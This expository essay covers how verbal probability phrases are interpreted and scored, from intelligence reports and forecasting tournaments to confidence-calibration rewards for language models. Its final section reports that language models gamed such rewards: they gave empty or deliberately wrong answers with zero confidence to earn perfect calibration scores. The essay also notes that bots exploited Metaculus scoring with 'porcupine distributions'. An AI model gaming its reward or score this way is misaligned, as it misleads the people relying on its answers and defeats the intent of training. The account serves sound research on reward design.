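They use it to evaluate a method for rewriting a language model's answers. In the most successful version, the model answers a question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree in meaning serves as its confidence. A correction fitted to 30% of the questions adjusts this confidence to match how often the model is right. The system then looks up the five hedging expressions whose distributions of readings are closest to the adjusted confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. The readings come from three small language models that simulate readers by judging how confident a sentence sounds. On an existing benchmark, their judgements correlated with human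 judgements at about 0.85.

Across five language models, rewriting reduced FD by an average of 22% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and by 66% on both TruthfulQA and the reading-comprehension test SQuAD 2.0. The generalized calibration error fell by 50% on MMLU, 45% on TruthfulQA and 59% on SQuAD 2.0. Asking the models to hedge, without rewriting, usually changed little. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, asking it to hedge lowered FD from 2.05 to 2.00, while rewriting lowered it to 0.46.

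After rewriting, FD was between 0.46 and 0.56, depending on the model and test. These figures are less impressive given that a model would score 0.5 by calling every answer "fifty-fifty", and much of the reduction could come from removing excess confidence. The chance that a correct answer sounds more confident than an incorrect one is better evidence that the new wording is informative. A chance of 50% is no better than luck, and rewriting raised it from 51% to 64% on MMLU, from 50% to 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and from 61% to 66% on TruthfulQA.

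To create an incentive, a scorer can instead average the Brier loss over the fitted distribution, which penalizes spread just as averaging over real listeners does. Yeh and colleagues tested this score too and counted it as a failure because it doesn't penalize a wrong answer more when readings agree. But it does stop the empty phrase from getting the best score. A speaker who believes 70% expects a loss of 0.21 from a phrase that everyone reads as 70%, and 0.33 from one whose readings are spread evenly over the whole scale.

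## Can listeners solve the problem by learning how a forecaster uses words?

A listener who has followed one forecaster for years can learn how often the events that forecaster calls "likely" happen. If they happen 80% of the time, the listener can read the word as 80%, whatever number an official list or a survey attaches to it. Such learning could remove much of the disagreement between listeners. It also changes the forecaster's incentives, because listeners now interpret each word by how the forecaster has used it before.

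### Translating between two vocabularies

The quickest way to learn how a forecaster uses words is to ask. Budescu and Karelitz (2003) tried this with 128 students in four experiments, reported in *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*. In most cases the students picked 5 to 11 phrases they normally used. They rated how well each phrase described eleven probabilities from 0 to 1, which gave a membership function for each phrase. Then they judged, in words and in numbers, the chance that a dart would hit the shaded area of partly shaded circles.

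The researchers used the ratings to translate the phrases of one student, the forecaster, into those of another, the listener. One method chose the listener's phrase whose membership function was closest to the forecaster's over the whole scale, and the other compared only the peaks. If the forecaster's "good chance" peaks at 70%, the peak method replaces it with the listener's phrase that peaks nearest 70%.

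Without translation, two students chose the same phrase for the same circle 4–6% of the time. Translation raised this to 19–35%, and neither method was clearly better. When the students used numbers, they agreed 29–40% of the time. *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004) likewise found that translation significantly reduced errors in all three of its studies.

The figure for untranslated phrases overstates the misunderstanding, since it counts "probable" and "likely" as a mismatch even if both students mean 70%. A more useful test for scoring compares the peak of a student's phrase with the numbers the same student gave to the same circles. The typical gap was about 10 percentage points, with almost no bias. Even a scorer who has each forecaster's own definitions will therefore often be noticeably wrong about the probability the forecaster means.

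Both students also saw the same circle, so they could disagree only about vocabulary. Budescu and Karelitz note that no translation could reconcile anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who had read the same study of second-hand smoke.

### Learning from examples

Listeners can also learn how a speaker uses words without a questionnaire. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed people 25 short videos in which an adult told a child about her chance of getting a gumball of the color she wanted. Viewers could see the mix of colors in the machine. A cautious speaker said "might" when 60% of the gumballs were the right color and "probably" at 90%, while a confident speaker said "might" at 25% and "probably" at 60%.

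The viewers then heard the same speaker describe a machine they could not see and guessed its contents. Those who had watched the cautious speaker inferred higher chances from both "might" and "probably". *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports a related experiment in which listeners formed separate expectations for different speakers.

Schuster and Degen compared several statistical models of this learning. The best one assumed that listeners learn both which probabilities a speaker thinks a word fits and which words the speaker prefers to use. Preferences matter because a speaker who avoids "almost certainly" may say "probably" for anything from 75% to 100%. A speaker with the same definitions who doesn't avoid "almost certainly" would use "probably" only up to 95%.

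These viewers saw the true chance every time, but people who follow real forecasts usually see only whether the event happened, which tells them much less. Suppose the events a forecaster calls "likely" happen 73% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, the observed frequency will typically be about 10 percentage points off, which is about as much as strangers disagreed about "likely" in Kucharski's quiz. Halving that error takes 80 forecasts. A weather forecaster may call 80 events "likely" within a year, but an analyst who covers one country's elections may never do so.

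### When the forecaster adjusts too

Suppose a forecaster can say only "unlikely" or "likely". Their beliefs are well calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at first they say "likely" whenever the belief is above 0.7. The events they call "unlikely" have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.7, so 35% of them happen. Of the events they call "likely", 85% happen. A listener who keeps track for long enough will read "unlikely" as 0.35 and "likely" as 0.85.

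If the forecaster's pay now depends on the Brier score of those readings, the switching point is halfway between them, at 0.6, and the forecaster starts to call a 65% chance "likely". The listener's record is then out of date, because only 80% of "likely" events and 30% of "unlikely" ones now happen. Once the listener learns this, the switching point moves to 0.55.

In general, if the forecaster switches words at t, the listener learns the readings t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the next switching point is

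t/2 + 1/4.

Each round halves the distance to 0.5. The last column of the table shows the average avoidable loss after the listener has caught up.

| "Likely" used above | Learned reading of "unlikely" | Learned reading of "likely" | Average avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.0308 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0233 |
| 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.775 | 0.0215 |
| 0.50 (final) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0208 |

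The loss falls because the forecaster and the listener both want a reading close to the truth, and each adjustment brings the reading closer. At 0.5, neither can do better by adjusting alone.

The end point of this process depends on the questions. If all the forecaster's beliefs lay between 0.5 and 1, the switching point would settle at 0.75, and the listener would correctly learn to read "unlikely" as 62.5%. A listener who learned a forecaster's vocabulary from one kind of question can therefore misread it on another.

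The score does not tie the words to their usual meanings either. Suppose the forecaster says "unlikely" for beliefs above 0.5 and "likely" for those below, and the listener has learned to read the words as 0.75 and 0.25. The average loss is still 0.0208. If only one of them went back to ordinary English, the listener would misread the forecasts, so neither has a reason to change. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis analyzed word meanings as conventions of this kind, which people follow because they expect others to. In practice, people usually settle on the ordinary English convention, since new listeners start from the usual meanings.

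A listener could also ignore the words and assume 50% every time. The forecaster's choice of word then doesn't affect the score, so the forecaster may as well choose at random, and the listener is right to ignore random words. This is stable too, although the average avoidable loss is 0.083, four times as high. But if the listener notices a slight pattern and reads the words as 0.49 and 0.51, the forecaster does best to switch words at 0.5, and the words become informative again.

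If new listeners keep arriving, the audience never fully learns how the forecaster uses words. Suppose half the audience is always new and reads the two words as 0.35 and 0.85, while the other half has learned the forecaster's habits. If the scorer averages their losses, the switching point settles at about 0.57. The regulars then correctly read "likely" as 0.78, but the newcomers still read it as 0.85.

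### When the forecaster wants a particular reaction

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled communication between a speaker and a listener with different interests. Their model fits a flood forecaster who cares about accuracy but also wants people to take precautions, and would ideally like them to read each forecast as a probability 10 points higher than the one the forecaster believes.

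This forecaster switches words at the belief t where t + 0.1 is halfway between the two readings. With learned readings, t + 0.1 = t/2 + 1/4, so t = 0.3. The listener learns to read "likely" as 65% and "unlikely" as 15%, which are the true frequencies. The exaggeration therefore doesn't mislead the listener on average, but it makes "likely" less informative and raises the average avoidable loss to 0.0308. If the forecaster wanted to add 25 points or more, they would say "likely" every time and the listener would learn nothing.

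When the forecaster wants to add 10 points, at most two words can keep distinct meanings in Crawford and Sobel's model, however many are available. A larger reward for accuracy would help. If the forecaster's gain from alarming people is proportional to the reading, doubling the weight on the Brier score halves the amount the forecaster wants to add, to 5 points. With two words, the switching point then moves to 0.4, and a third word can also keep a distinct meaning.

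### Is there any advantage in being vague?

In these examples, a listener who has learned enough knows the exact probability at which the forecaster switches from one word to the next. Real probability words have no such exact boundaries. In *Why is Language Vague?*, an economics paper first written in 1999, Lipman (2025) asks why people tolerate this vagueness. Lipman calls a word precise if it picks out a well-defined set, so "above 50%" is precise, though not very informative. "Probably" is vague because no tiny change in the probability seems enough to make it wrong.

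In Lipman's model, a speaker and a listener want the same outcome, and language is vague when the speaker sometimes uses one word and sometimes another for the same observation. A vague speaker is in effect choosing at random among several fixed rules for using words. Always following the best of those rules would do at least as well, because an average can't exceed the best result in it. The same reasoning applies to the listener. Precise language is therefore never worse than vague language when interests coincide, even if there are very few words.

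Lipman thinks vagueness probably is useful and takes the result as a sign that the standard model leaves something out. But several obvious explanations for its usefulness fail within the model. If "tall" means something different for newborns and basketball players, each group can have its own exact cutoff. If speakers are unsure of what they saw, they can state exactly how confident they are.

Another explanation for vague words is that people learn them from examples, which teach the clear cases but not the boundary. Lipman answers that, for height, a dictionary and a tape measure would settle where the boundary lies. This answer is weaker for probability words because a published word list can serve as the dictionary, but a listener has no way to measure someone else's belief.

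Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, reply that a vague word can convey the shape of a speaker's uncertainty. In their example, a speaker thinks that 40 people probably attended an event, gives 30 and 50 some chance, and can't quite rule out anything from 10 to 70. A listener who hears the precise phrase "between 10 and 70" treats every number in the range as equally probable, while one who hears "around 40" gives the middle more weight. The gap between the speaker's distribution and the listener's, measured by KL divergence, is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40". KL divergence is also the avoidable loss under the log score, so a speaker paid by that score would prefer the vague phrase.

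This comparison leaves out explicit probabilities, such as "a 64% chance that it was 40". Lipman replies that the advantage of "around" depends on such statements being harder to make. The example is also about a quantity, and conveying the shape of the speaker's uncertainty can't improve the expected score for a yes-or-no event.

Other replies suggest why listeners stay uncertain. Lipman describes a model by Andreas Blume and Oliver Board in which the listener doesn't know which words the speaker has available, so can't tell whether a word reflects the speaker's belief or a limited vocabulary. Franke argues in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* that vagueness across a population is natural because people learn their words from different experiences. If so, a listener could learn one forecaster's usage well and still misread the next.

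### How audiences judge forecasters in practice

Audiences often hold one surprising outcome against a forecaster, though a listener who learned from a long record would not, because some "unlikely" events should happen. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark point out that if "unlikely" means 20%, such an event will happen one time in five, yet people may treat the forecast as an error. In their experiments, forecasters lost more credibility after such an event if they had said "unlikely" than if they had said "20%" or "10–30%". In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, the format had made no difference to credibility before people knew the outcome.

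These studies tested only forecasts that seemed wrong afterwards. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also tested forecasts that seemed right. Participants imagined following a financial adviser who had called a large rise in a stock "unlikely" or "likely", or had given it a low or high percentage chance. After learning what the stock did, they rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

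When advisers gave a stock a low chance of rising and it rose anyway, those who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". When the stock did not rise, those who had said "unlikely" had more credibility. The format made no difference for high forecasts. The second experiment, with 601 people, showed the same pattern. Advisers who gave a number were rated 0.80 standard deviations more credible when the stock rose, and those who said "unlikely" were rated 0.46 more credible when it did not. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 20% chance will see it happen only one time in five, so on these figures saying "unlikely" is better for their reputation overall.

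Collins and Mandel attribute this to the direction of the phrase. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas "a 20% chance" could suggest either choice. Once they accounted for how clearly the forecast implied a recommendation and whether that advice worked out, the size of the forecast's error was almost unrelated to credibility. But this was a weak test of whether audiences care about degrees of probability, because the error in the number condition could be only 25 or 75 points, which showed little more than whether the adviser had been on the right side.

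Teigen found a sharper conflict between direction and probability. One forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When a different group heard that the price did reach $20, two thirds said the first forecaster was "more right". The forecaster with the higher probability would have received the better Brier score.

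A forecaster who wants to impress such an audience has a reason to choose the phrase that points toward the more probable outcome, much as a forecaster scored by absolute error does.

Vague words also let a forecaster wait for the outcome and then claim to have meant whatever fits it best. This amounts to scoring a range at whichever end gives the lower loss, and Seidenfeld and colleagues found that this rule would reward the widest possible range. If the forecaster could pick any number from the middle 80% of readings in Kucharski's quiz after the outcome, "realistic possibility" would give a lower expected Brier loss than "likely" whenever the forecaster's own probability was below about 94%.

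The credibility experiments suggest that this defense has limits. Listeners may disagree about the number behind "unlikely", but they agree that it points toward the event not happening, and advisers who used the word lost more credibility when the event happened than those who gave a number. Mandel has cited the results of Jenkins and colleagues as evidence against the belief that verbal forecasts protect intelligence agencies from blame. A phrase such as "realistic possibility" may be easier to defend, since it doesn't clearly commit the forecaster to either outcome. A scorer can prevent this defense by recording listeners' readings before anyone knows what happened.

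## What has happened when published forecasts in prose were scored?

Forecasters who decide afterwards what a vague phrase meant may honestly believe their interpretation. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political analysts' memories of their own probabilities drifted 10 to 15 points toward what had happened. They suspect that analysts also remember "may occur" as "probable" when the event occurs and as "improbable" when it doesn't, so they recommend having someone other than the author interpret the forecast.

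*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes the full method. The researchers list the future events that a document forecasts, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out any event that depends on a condition. Several readers then estimate the probability that the document implies for each event, regardless of their own views, and the researchers average these estimates. Separate raters, who see neither the document nor the estimates, research what happened and rate each event on a five-point scale from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers can then score the average probabilities against these outcomes with any ordinary formula.

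### One sentence about Iraq

In a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies jointly wrote that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability" in Iraq. Lehner and colleagues split this forecast into two events, one about violence and one about stability.

Two readers inferred probabilities of 80% and 85% that outsiders would *not* be a major driver of violence by July 2009, and a third gave no answer, so the forecast was about 83%. One rater judged that outsiders had been a major driver, and the other couldn't tell. A single verdict was enough if nobody contradicted it, so the forecast got an absolute error of 0.83. Its Brier loss would be 0.68.

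The event about stability had the same readings, but the one rater who reached a verdict judged it true, so the error was 0.17. Half of the sentence was therefore scored as a bad miss and the other half as a good forecast, and each score depended on one person's opinion of what a "major driver" is.

### Fourteen documents

The full test covered nine forecasts from the intelligence company Stratfor, three documents from the defense publisher Jane's, and the declassified judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates. These fourteen documents made forecasts about 237 events, mostly concerning Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism. Three people with long experience in intelligence or policy read all of the documents.

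These readers agreed fairly well. For the 201 events that all three rated, the intraclass correlation was 0.70, meaning that about 70% of the variation in readings came from differences between the events and the rest from the readers. Averaging three such readers is more dependable and raises the figure to about 0.88. But one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%, so a document's score depends partly on who reads it.

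The raters determined the outcomes of 187 events, of which 115 had happened. The mean absolute error was 0.356, which looks poor given that calling every event certain to happen would have produced an error of 0.385. Calibration looked much better, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the probabilities readers took from the words and how often the events happened. Of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 (80%) happened.

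Lehner and colleagues attribute the contrast to authors leaving out obvious forecasts and preferring to describe what they expect to happen. As a result, 61% of the readings were between 0.7 and 0.9. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75% every time has an expected absolute error of 0.375. The researchers therefore trust the calibration result more and acknowledge that absolute error isn't a proper score.

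The probabilities read from the prose averaged 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that didn't. Giving every event a 61% chance would also have been well calibrated but less informative.

Readers studied eleven of the documents years later, when they might have known the outcomes. To check for hindsight, the team also had them read three Stratfor forecasts in March 2011, early in the year the forecasts covered. Hindsight should have made the probabilities readers inferred from the older documents better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but the probabilities from the newer documents separated them better. This is only weak evidence against hindsight, because the documents also differed in content. Of the 52 events in the newer set, 14 came from a single forecast about Sudan, where readers inferred very low probabilities for things that never happened.

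### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as a probability. American intelligence agencies ran one internally, using points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared its prices with the forecasts implied by 41 intelligence reports, each reflecting the consensus of analysts from several agencies.

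The researchers drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who didn't take part in the market read the reports, though most questions had only two or three readers. Each reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order: their own before reading, the one the report implied, the one it implied in light of later events, and their own after reading.

The market was more accurate than the reports, with a mean absolute error of 0.302 compared with 0.416. Brier scores gave a similar result, and it made little difference whether the researchers averaged the readings before or after scoring.

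The market had newer information, because questions reached it 13 to 237 days after the report came out. But its lead was smallest for the questions with the longest delays. When readers took later events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

Neither the reports nor the market forecast well in absolute terms. Of the 24 events that readers put at around 70%, only 8 happened. The market did no better, with 4 of 15 happening at that level. Going by the published calibration figures, about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered "no" to every question would have had an absolute error of about 0.18, much lower than that of either the reports or the market. Answering 18% every time would have given a Brier loss of about 0.15, although nobody knew that frequency in advance.

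### Did the readers report their own opinions?

Readers who have just written down their own forecast may struggle to ignore it when judging what a report implies. Stastny and Lehner tested this by checking whether readers who were more confident than the average implied probability also read the report as more confident than average. Readers' own forecasts and their readings of the report fell on the same side of that average 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if opinions had no influence. Stastny and Lehner called the effect small and concluded that the readers had done a reasonable job.

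Mandel (2019) disagreed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. In the same data, readers' own forecasts and their readings of the reports had a correlation of 0.52. Readers who forecast well also gave readings that made the reports look accurate. Mandel then compared all the forecasts using the Brier score.

| Source of the probability | Mean Brier loss |
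|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| Implied by the report | 0.252 |
| Implied by the report, given later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

Individual readers working alone did about as well as the market. Mandel argues that it is odd for them to beat the specialists who wrote the reports, and that the reports' extra error may have come from the difficulty of extracting a probability from a whole report.

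In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) use the weather to show why a correlation between readers' own opinions and their interpretations of a forecast doesn't prove bias. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast, the two sets of numbers will rise and fall together because summer is warmer than winter. The fair comparison is with the correlation between one reader's opinion and *another* reader's interpretation, since neither can influence the other. That correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 within the same reader. The difference between the squares of these figures suggests that personal opinion accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in interpretations.

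This answers the objection that the readings were mostly personal opinion, although an estimate from five readers is rough. It doesn't explain why the readers' own forecasts were as good as the market's. That finding also depends on the score used, since the readers' initial forecasts had a much larger absolute error (0.371) than the market's (0.302). The Brier score is the better guide because it is proper, and it supports Mandel's side.

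Disagreement between readers may explain part of the reports' poor scores. In 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readings differed by at least 50 percentage points. When two readings differ that much, their average Brier loss is at least 0.0625 higher than the loss for the average reading. That is about as large as the gap between the reports and the market, but it applies to only about a quarter of these questions.

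The two sides also want to measure different things. Mandel wants to know how well the analysts forecast. Lehner and Stastny deny that a report must contain one correct probability and say they measured reports as readers understood them. Readers' understanding is the right thing to measure for a policymaker who acts on a report, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the agencies' analysts know less than a market does.

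Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts, with some analysts answering in the seven official terms and others in numbers. Researchers could then separate poor forecasting from poor communication.

A report can also be useful apart from its forecasts. In 37 cases, readers changed their probability in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes brought them closer to the truth. The readers apparently learned from the report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion.

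### When the event is vague too

Stratfor forecast in 2006 that the Iranian nuclear crisis "likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down." Even if everyone read "likely" as 70%, a scorer would still need to know what counts as backing down. A negotiated settlement could be a retreat by Iran, a retreat by the other side, or a result both sides call a victory.

Lehner and colleagues kept such phrases and let readers and raters decline to answer. This preserves what the author wrote, but 50 of the 237 events had no outcome as a result. When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If each rater is right with probability a and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 79% agreement implies that each is right about 88% of the time. The researchers corrected the calibration curve for these errors, and it hardly changed. But raters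 who rely on the same news coverage could make the same mistakes, and would then be less accurate than their agreement suggests.

Errors in judging outcomes also weaken the incentive to be honest, even under a proper score. Suppose an author believes an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one rater with 88% accuracy judges whether it happened. The chance that the rater says "yes" is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80%. The author gets the best expected Brier score if readers infer about 80% rather than 90%, because the score rewards predicting the rater's verdict.

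Dropping unclear outcomes can have the opposite effect. Suppose the author believes there is a 70% chance that Tehran will back down. If it does, raters will always recognize it, but if it doesn't, they will be unable to decide half the time. Among the cases that count, "yes" has a probability of 0.70/(0.70 + 0.15), or 82%, so the author scores best by sounding more confident than they are.

Stastny and Lehner rewrote most vague events as more precise questions. In an invented example that resembles the real reports, the analysts say they can't rule out that one group will confront another's militia, which could lead to widespread fighting. The resulting question asks whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least 10 on each side, before a fixed date. This question is much easier to resolve, but the report never gave a probability for it. The event is also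 narrower than "widespread fighting", so a reader who judges its probability from the report's tone may infer too high a number.

That problem can't explain the whole result. The researchers left 28 of the 99 questions vague, and the market's lead on those (0.127) was slightly larger than on the precise ones (0.107).

### Why tournaments ask for numbers

Forecasting tournaments avoid this guesswork by settling beforehand what the forecast and the event mean. On Metaculus, people answer a yes-or-no question with a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%, limits that keep the log score from reaching minus infinity. They forecast a quantity by drawing a probability distribution.

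Questions need the same precision. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking what the country will score in a named report on political freedom. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, written for a 2026 contest, gives "Will Congress do a good job?" as a bad example and "Will Congress's approval rating be above 40% on December 1?" as a better one.

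Careful wording doesn't prevent every dispute. Under its general rules, Metaculus (2025) has sole discretion over outcomes and doesn't score ambiguous questions. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

Tournaments that include AI systems have kept to numerical forecasts, even though these systems write fluent prose. Metaculus (2026) limited its summer tournament to yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with top human forecasters, opened to public entries in 2025. Teams download 500 questions and upload a file of forecasts within a day (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

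AI systems now do very well under these rules. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots in the summer Metaculus tournament by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the open question is how far this success extends to less traditional kinds of forecasts.

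Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) requires bots to post a comment explaining their reasoning with each forecast. But under the 2024 rules, these rationales "will not themselves be scored", and the 2026 scores also use only the submitted probabilities. A bot that submits 90% would therefore get the same score even if most people would read its explanation as 60%.

Forecasters can sometimes game numerical forecasts too. Metaculus first scored a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month as if fractions of an aircraft were possible. Some bot makers improve their scores on such questions by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Human forecasters can't easily do this because they draw their curves on a screen. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts the question to a format with separate whole-number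 outcomes.

### What authors might do if they expected a score

Both studies scored already published reports, so they don't show how authors would respond to the scoring method. The incentives it creates depend on its details.

Under absolute error, an author who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a better score from writing "almost certain". The agency would have to use a proper score, such as the Brier score of the average reading, to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

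Even then, authors would choose which forecasts to make. Ten well-calibrated forecasts at 75% have an expected average Brier loss of 0.19. Adding ten safe forecasts at 99% brings the average down to 0.10 without telling the reader anything useful. Authors could also put risky claims in "if" clauses, which the method leaves out, or describe an event so vaguely that no rater can judge whether it happened.

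Scoring every author on the same fixed list of questions would prevent this. Lehner and colleagues recommend doing so when comparing sources, but readers would then have to infer answers to questions that some reports barely address.

Analysts have also objected that scoring would discourage early warnings about unlikely dangers. Lehner and colleagues reply that a warning of "a small chance" is well calibrated if most such dangers never happen. But the score would depend on the wording. For a danger with a 10% chance, "might happen" has an expected Brier loss of 0.18 and "unlikely" about 0.10, if each phrase is scored at its average reading in Kucharski's quiz. An author who worries that "unlikely" sounds too reassuring could write "a 10% chance", which scores slightly better than "unlikely".

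A successful warning is harder to score, because it may lead policymakers to prevent the event. Lehner and colleagues suggest having independent judges assess which forecasts influenced events, then adjusting statistically for that influence. This could make the measurements fairer, but forecasters would still have a reason to prefer forecasts that nobody acts on.

Authors might also try to offset their readers' opinions. Suppose readers interpret a forecast by giving 80% weight to the probability the text conveys and 20% to the probability they already believed. An author who thinks an event is 80% likely, writing for readers who think it is 40% likely, would have to make the text convey 90% for them to read it as 80%.

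The most useful response would be for authors to test their drafts. Lehner and Stastny suggest that analysts ask colleagues what probabilities a report implies before publishing it, and tighten the language if the answers differ from what the analysts intended. An author who thinks an event is 70% likely, but whose colleagues read the draft as saying 40% and 90%, would know to rewrite the sentence, whether or not anyone later scored the report.

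## Does rewarding a language model for the number it states make its words honest?

Unlike scoring reports that are already published, training a language model changes how the forecaster behaves. In the simplest method, the model answers a question, states its confidence as a number rather than in words, and earns a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence.

Developers commonly train models on hard questions with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question many times and training reinforces the attempts that get the highest reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't penalize wild guesses or give the model any reward for stating its confidence accurately.

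### Rewarding the answer as well as the number

A Brier score on the stated confidence seems to fix this, but if it is the only reward, a model facing a hard question can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. When an answer has a chance p of being right, honestly stating p earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest, at 0, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw a model they had already trained to answer questions begin to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy 0%.

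Their solution is to reward correctness too. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The first term doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence to state is still p. Stating p earns an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

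The log score does not combine with correctness in the same way. The table shows the expected reward for stating an honest confidence under each method.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
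| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 to 5 lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite bonus removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence, q. For the Brier score, this gap is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it grows without limit as q approaches 0.

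Even the Brier score can reward deliberate errors if it has too much weight relative to correctness. At double weight, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is between 0 and 1/2, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the Brier score's weight must be no more than 1.

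Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a task where the model had to guess the next in a series of random draws from five options. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. The model trained with the log score almost always chose −1 with zero confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log score did not cause this, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier score (59.5% against 62.1%). But Tan and colleagues found models selectively giving wrong answers on realistic questions under rewards that favor doing so.

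On HotpotQA, a small Qwen model trained with the combined Brier reward had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 when the reward was for correctness alone. Accuracy hardly changed, and the Brier loss was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.24 it would have scored by stating 62% every time. Still, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. On six other sets of questions, the average calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

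### Variants from 2026

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model give several answers, each with a confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, it might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, this produced more correct diagnoses overall, but the first diagnosis listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give a single answer.

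Lee and Lee (2026) found in *RL-ARC* that the combined reward can reduce accuracy. One Llama model's accuracy on mathematics was 59% after training for correctness alone and 52% after training with the combined reward. Their own method raised this to 57% and improved calibration. In their method, the model also states a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and with the square of the second number when the answer is wrong.

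These extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model chooses both numbers, it maximizes its reward by stating about 58% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. An incentive to understate confidence may improve calibration in practice, because these models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

All these methods are limited because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model states at least 90% in every attempt at a question, training can't reward 60%, even when 60% would have scored better.

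### A reader with an unknown threshold

The combined reward, which sums two goals, can also be derived from how a reader might use the answer. Suppose a reader relies on an answer only if the stated confidence is at least t. Relying on the answer is worth 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and ignoring it is worth 2t − 1. If the answer has a chance p of being right, relying on it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the reader should rely on it exactly when p is above t.

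Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the model doesn't know t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model states q, the reader relies on the answer when t is below q and ignores it otherwise. Averaging over t gives

- q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and
- −q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt = −q² for a wrong one,

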